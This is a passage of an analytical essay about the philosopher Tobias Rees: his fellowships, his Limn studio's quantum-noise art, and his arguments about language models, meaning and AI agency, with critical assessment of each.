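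### Philosophers at AI companies by 2026

The companies did start hiring philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, with Harvey Lederman about to join, and Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind. In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had "just hired a whole bunch of" philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

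Much of their work concerns how a model should behave. Askell led the writing of the constitution that sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its model Claude. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* describes problems such as whether a system should follow strict rules against lying and coercion or weigh harms against benefits, and how to make it admit ignorance instead of flattering the user. Other philosophers work for AI companies as contractors. In a comment on the Daily Nous list, Samuel Elgin describes giving a model a moral dilemma, challenging the weak points in its argument, and reporting to the company on how well it reasoned.

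Rees wanted engineers to see that they were redefining the human, and he wanted artists involved. But the companies mostly hired people trained in ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind to help with problems the companies had already identified. A philosopher who decides how Claude should respond to a lie can affect millions of conversations without asking whether "the human" is an outdated concept.

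The two kinds of work overlap. Shevlin (2026), a philosopher at Google DeepMind, says he researches machine minds and relationships between humans and AI, subjects close to Rees's own. Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters* describes workshops in which a DeepMind philosopher helps engineers turn ethical concerns into concrete changes. These workshops resemble the daily contact ToftH wanted, except that the philosopher is on staff and the aim is a better product.

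Rees's campaign probably did not cause the hiring. He isn't mentioned in The Week, the Daily Nous list, or Daily Nous' *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a long New York Times feature on philosophers in AI. The dates also make it unlikely. Baird (2026), in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, reports that a friend told Gabriel to apply to DeepMind in 2017, before Rees had made his first calls. Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Long before that, the AI company Cycorp employed philosophers as "ontological engineers" to put common sense into formal logic. Tim O'Keefe, who was one of them, recalls this in a comment on the Daily Nous list. Rees may have influenced people in private conversations that left no record. A simpler explanation is that companies needed philosophers once their products could talk to the public about almost anything. Rees saw early that these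 companies would want philosophers, though he expected them to do different work.

Critics of the hiring call it "ethics-washing", meaning that a company employs philosophers to look responsible without changing what it does. The Week reports fears that philosophical research is becoming part of the labs' marketing, and that even philosophers who are free to direct their own work ultimately answer to investors. Oisín Keohane, a philosopher at Dundee, is more favorable. He is quoted in the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026) as saying that anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it, but he also noted that Anthropic had refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal shows that a company can hold to a principle under pressure, though its philosophers may not have been the reason.

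Rees anticipated the charge, insisting in Quartz that his goal was not to supply "philosophical and artistic means for corporate ends". His first fellows had some independence from the companies because a think tank and a charity paid them. But they still needed the companies' permission to be there, and a company could advertise their presence without acting on anything they said. Their independence is harder to judge from 2020, when the program hired a director of operations whose duties included "client strategy". By 2021 it was calling Google and Facebook clients. It doesn't appear to have published whether these clients paid, or how much. Hoffman, its main individual backer, sat on the board of Microsoft, one of the companies Rees had been trying to persuade.

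## What has he said and built in AI since 2022?

### Limn and the fellowships

Rees's next organization, Limn, a studio for philosophy, art and AI, was much smaller than ToftH. He probably founded it in late 2023 or early 2024. In August 2023 the Rockefeller Foundation still introduced him as founder and chairman of ToftH, without mentioning Limn. In 2024 he gave an interview as Limn's chief executive for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Schmidt Sciences calls Limn an AI studio, while the LAS Art Foundation, a Berlin organization that commissions art about new technology, calls it a non-profit research lab. Credits in LAS's *Digital Booklet* (2026) list two people under Limn's name, Rees and Marius Jopen.

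Limn mostly makes moving images. For one video, "overflow", it prompted its own AI system to categorize an ambiguous drawing, and the system tries one category after another without settling on any. *Noema* published the video with an interview in 2025. Its page for Rees shows another video, which Limn made by running 16mm film of a mustard field through the same system. It is unclear from the captions how the system works or whether Limn trained the model itself.

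*We Felt a Star Dying*, an installation by the French artist Laure Prouvost, opened in a former Berlin power station in February 2025. Prouvost developed it over two years with Rees and Hartmut Neven, who runs Google's quantum computing lab. According to the exhibition's curator, Carly Whitefield, in Something Curated (2025), the title was inspired by Prouvost's visit to the lab in 2024, when a solar flare had left the computer's quantum bits unable to hold their state. Whitefield also names the Artist Placement Group, which put artists into companies and government offices in the 1960s, as a forerunner. It would be an equally good precedent for ToftH.

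Limn built the image model. To train an ordinary diffusion model, engineers add random noise to pictures step by step until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse the process. The noise normally follows a bell curve, but Limn used noise that Neven had recorded from Google's quantum computer. According to LAS Art Foundation's *Digital Booklet* (2025), the model could not fully remove this noise, so the images came out fleeting and abstract.

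The foundation attributes this to the nature of quantum noise, which it says is "not statistical". But quantum physics predicts the statistics of such noise, though not single outcomes, and a recording of it is a list of numbers like any other. A diffusion model can also produce strange pictures from ordinary noise if the noise has an unfamiliar distribution. The foundation reports no comparison between quantum noise and ordinary noise of this kind, so it is unclear what the quantum computer contributed to the images. Its chief executive, Bettina Kames, had earlier described the experiment in grander terms, telling The Art Newspaper (2024) that the team had run images and sounds "on quantum circuits".

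The installation travelled to Turin and then, according to the LAS Art Foundation, to the Grand Palais in Paris. The foundation's quantum program won a European Commission prize for collaboration. Limn also supplied a model based on quantum noise for some scenes of *Liminals*, a 2026 film by Pierre Huyghe, who had been one of ToftH's first artist fellows. According to the gallery Esther Schipper, Rees also contributed by talking with Huyghe about quantum physics as something outside human categories.

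Rees's AI2050 fellowship has produced less public work. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, made him a senior fellow in 2023. He was to write histories of eleven concepts, including agency, truth, machine and work, and to work with engineers to study how AI changes them. The only result Schmidt Sciences lists is the 2024 interview. In it, Rees said he was spending some of the fellowship money on a podcast, *In The Wild*, in which he would listen to AI researchers describe their work and tell them which parts had no precedent in the history of thought. It is unclear whether any episodes came out.

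His biographies mention the Google fellowship only briefly. *Noema* calls him a senior visiting fellow, while GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, calls him a visiting fellow. Neither gives dates, a team or duties. He had contact with Google through his work with Neven, but the biographies don't connect that work with the fellowship.

### Three concepts of language

Rees set out his main argument about language models in *Non-Human Words* (2022), an essay for the journal *Dædalus* about GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He argues that people in the West had thought about language in three ways before GPT-3, each of which included an idea of what a human is.

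Rees writes that ancient and medieval authors believed a divine reason, or *logos*, ordered the world and that humans had received a spark of it. Anyone who studied the structure of language was therefore studying the structure of reality. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes and René Descartes began to treat words as names that humans invent to sort and store their experience. On this view, language separated humans from nature, which had no words. Shortly after 1900, the German philosopher Ernst Cassirer described humans as beings who find themselves in a meaningless world and use symbols to give it meaning.

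Rees thinks GPT-3 fits none of these. He compares it with the work of the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who distinguished the act of speaking from the system that makes it possible. We are all born into an existing language that limits what we can say. Linguists can study how its elements relate to one another without asking what any speaker intended, an approach called structuralism. GPT-3 turns words into numbers, calculates from huge amounts of text how they relate, and predicts which word is likely to come next. Rees writes that earlier structuralists only analyzed language, whereas engineers have now built machines that produce it. If a system of relations is enough for language, human language is one variety among many, along with the clicks of sperm whales and the chemical signals of bacteria.

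The comparison describes well how a language model works. It doesn't show that speakers are dispensable, because GPT-3 learned the relations between words from people who mostly had something to say. As Rees notes, Saussure conceded that language doesn't really exist apart from individuals. Saussure separated the two to study language, and Rees turns this method into a claim about what language is.

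### The dispute with Emily Bender

The linguist Emily Bender had argued that systems like GPT-3 have the form of language without its meaning. In a 2020 paper that Rees quotes, she and Alexander Koller define form as anything observable, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between that form and something outside language. Their best-known example is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. Its imitation works until a bear attacks one of the islanders, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never encountered a stick. Bender and other colleagues later called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability.

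Rees replies that Bender's objection assumes only humans can give things meaning, an assumption he dates to Cassirer, a little more than a century ago. He thinks people before then would not have understood it, and he sees no reason why people after GPT-3 should keep it.

But as with his history of "the human", a concept's age does not settle whether it is true. The concept of the gene is about as old as Cassirer's, and nobody rejects it for that reason. Structuralism is no older, since Saussure's lectures appeared as a book in 1916. Rees's history is also doubtful. Bender defines meaning as a relation between words and something outside them, and this definition owes little to Cassirer. It is much closer to Hobbes's account of names, and even to a line Rees quotes from Aristotle, that spoken words are symbols of mental experience.

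Rees broadens Bender's claim. He writes that, for her, "non-humans" have a priori no way to learn meaning. In the paper, she and Koller say this about a system trained only on form, which would not include a robot with a camera or a real parrot. To answer her, Rees needed to show that the relations among words carry enough information about the world to make up for what is missing from the training data.

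By the end of the essay he comes close to agreeing with her. He cites an estimate that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, more than twice the number he calculates for everyone publishing on WordPress. He says these words have no basis in experience, an intent to communicate or a concern for truth. Then he wonders whether worrying about that is already a mistake.

Some of the essay's dates are wrong. Rees dates Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* to 1630, seven years too early, though this makes little difference to his argument. It matters more that he places Peter Abelard in the early fourteenth century with William of Ockham, and says the ancient view of language went unchallenged until about 1300. Abelard died in 1142, so medieval scholars were disputing that view long before Rees says they were. He also claims that nobody wrote personally about everyday boredom, disease or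 fear before the later eighteenth century, but Michel de Montaigne was writing about his kidney stones in the 1580s. These cases suggest that the three concepts overlapped for centuries. In *Plastic Reason*, Rees had described change in neuroscience as this kind of overlap.

### In-betweenness

In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture* (February 2025), Rees gave Nathan Gardels, *Noema*'s editor-in-chief, a broader account of what is new about AI. Until the early 2000s, most AI systems followed rules that engineers had written and failed when no rule covered a situation. Deep learning systems find regularities in data and apply them to new cases. They therefore share some qualities with living beings and others with machines, but Rees says they can't be reduced to either. He calls this in-betweenness. One lesson he draws is that something can have agency without being alive or having an inner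 life.

Whether this is a discovery depends on the word "agency". Rees told Schmidt Sciences that he means doing things on one's own, based on what one has learned. AI systems do that, but his definition leaves out having aims of one's own, which is why people thought agency required an inner life. Lifeless agents are not new either. Companies sign contracts and go to court, and Hobbes called the state an "artificial man". Rees also says deep learning systems are no longer deterministic, but he confuses this with the fact that engineers don't write the rules a trained network follows. In principle, the network still computes the same result from the same input. A chatbot's answers vary mainly because its designers program it to pick at random among likely words.

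Latent space is the most interesting idea in the interview, and it comes closer to answering Bender. During training, a language model builds an internal map of how words relate. Rees compares it to a cloud of points, each representing a word, with related words close together, but in tens of thousands of dimensions instead of three. This map determines what the model can "think". He believes human brains make similar maps with fewer dimensions, and he imagines an AI that would let people use its map to have thoughts no human brain could produce alone.

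His best example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It made moves that seemed to him to come from outside the human history of the game. Grandmasters learned from it, which supports his idea. But a language model learns from human writing, so the model's map may be much less foreign than he hopes. Chess players can also test a strange move by playing on, while Rees doesn't explain how anyone would test a strange philosophical thought.

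Rees is less careful about the details. He suggests that the newest models may have millions of dimensions, but he gives no source for this figure, and GPT-3 represents each piece of text with only 12,288 numbers. He says humans cannot observe the map from outside, but researchers can read every number in it and only have trouble interpreting them. He also credits AI with a "nascent sense of truth", because he thinks truths form a consistent pattern while each error is different. But people repeat popular misconceptions consistently too, and a model that learns from their writing can pick these up.

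Rees hopes that humans and AI will form a symbiosis, an idea he takes from the computer scientist Joseph Licklider. Licklider opened a 1960 essay with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which need each other. Rees also defines symbiosis as dependence, but insists that he isn't describing human dependence on AI. He seems to want a close partnership. He gives one practical example, an AI that runs only on a person's device, reads their emails, messages and photos, and shows them patterns in their life that they might want to change. He compares this to Greek and Roman exercises in self-examination.

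He again calls for a Bauhaus to develop such uses, this time in the form of "philosophical R&D labs" where philosophers and engineers would build AI together. Hankins (2026), in *AI, Bauhaus and the Case for Philosophical R&D*, welcomes the proposal and takes its main point to be that human concepts are changing too slowly to keep up with the technology. Rees predicts decades of turmoil if people keep understanding AI in old terms.

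In *Philosophically discontinuous times?*, the technology writer Doug Belshaw says he read the interview several times and decided it was "bollocks". He finds it grand and vague, distrusts anyone who divides history into epochs, and advises readers to follow the money, pointing to Rees's positions at Limn, Schmidt Sciences and Google. Some of this criticism is unfair. Belshaw mocks Rees for dropping the names of Karl Jaspers, Karl Marx and Martin Heidegger, but Gardels brought up all three. He also quotes passages he finds absurd without arguing against them. His point about money is fair, though, because Rees runs a philosophical lab and ends the interview by asking for investment in such labs.

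The charge of vagueness is easiest to support from what Rees said elsewhere. In the booklet for Prouvost's installation, which appeared six days after the interview, he calls quantum processes a "philosophical event" too. He says they break the distinctions between natural and technical, alive and non-living, human and machine, and being and thing. He had told Gardels that AI breaks the same four distinctions. An engineer learns little about a chatbot from a description that fits the noise in a quantum computer equally well.

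### Meaning and reasoning

Rees made this argument in a lecture at Freiburg, Germany, on October 28, 2025. He called AI an earthquake of magnitude "11 out of 10" for Europe, whose philosophy had rested for 2,500 years on concepts that AI does not fit. According to the University of Freiburg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said Europe lacked the data centers, chip factories, cheap energy and skilled people to compete. But he argued that Silicon Valley and Abu Dhabi cared only whether AI worked and made money, while Europe had a long tradition of reflecting on meaning. Because AI is "meaningless per se", he said, Europe should create spaces where meaning can arise.

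This is hard to reconcile with *Non-Human Words*, in which he treated the idea that humans make meaning and machines do not as a relic. He may be using "meaning" both for what words refer to and for what matters in a person's life. He had told Gardels that AI "cannot be smart for me", because people need their own insights to live by. That distinction removes the contradiction but still reserves one important ability for humans, much as Cassirer did. Calling Europe's philosophical tradition its great advantage is also odd if AI has made that tradition's concepts obsolete.

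His other recent talks are closer to the interview. In Singapore in November 2025, he described AI as something that was "never alive" but has its own agency, according to NTU's *SHAPE x STEM Talk Series* (2025). He also argued there that universities need to go beyond cooperation between disciplines to "postdisciplinarity". The Berggruen Institute's undated notice for his talk on in-betweenness describes AI systems as neither human minds nor mere tools. It lists the philosopher Zhan Yiwen of Beijing Normal University as commentator.

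Rees told Gardels that intelligence consists of learning and reasoning, and that deep learning systems excel at learning but are not so good at reasoning. Once trained, he said, they cannot revise what they have learned and "can only infer". His claim about reasoning is now out of date. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and few examples of reasoning are clearer than that. Weinberg (2026) linked to an early report of the proof in *Mini-Heap*, a list of links for philosophers. Rees may still be right that a trained model doesn't keep learning from what it does, since it can produce a proof without changing afterwards.

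The proof also supports his larger argument. Mathematicians work with formal relations, so a machine built on structuralist lines should do best at mathematics. For the same reason, the proof does not settle Bender's question, which was about words for physical things like sticks and bears.

### Control and regulation

Rees seems to have said little in public about AI safety or regulation. His fullest remarks come from the 2023 interview with the Rockefeller Foundation, in which he recalls a 2019 meeting at its conference center in Bellagio, Italy. A European Commission official said there that nobody should build technical systems that humans cannot fully control and understand. Rees objected that this was not so easy. "Then don't build them," she replied. He took this as fear of change, found it a bit shocking, and said he was "squarely on the side of the new".

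The official was talking about safety, and Rees answered with a point about attitudes. Someone can be curious about a technology and still oppose releasing it before it can be controlled. His own theory makes her concern more pressing. In the same interview, he says that AI has an agency that can't be reduced to the people who build or use it. If so, someone must work out who is responsible for what it does and how to stop it, but he discusses neither.

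Rees admits that AI sometimes leaves him at a loss, and he wants the people who build it to work closely with the people who regulate it. In *Non-Human Words* he had called it naive to think that anyone could regulate the new world with the old concepts. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies largely on concepts from product safety law, such as risk, provider and conformity assessment. Rees does not seem to have said which of these concepts fail or what should replace them.
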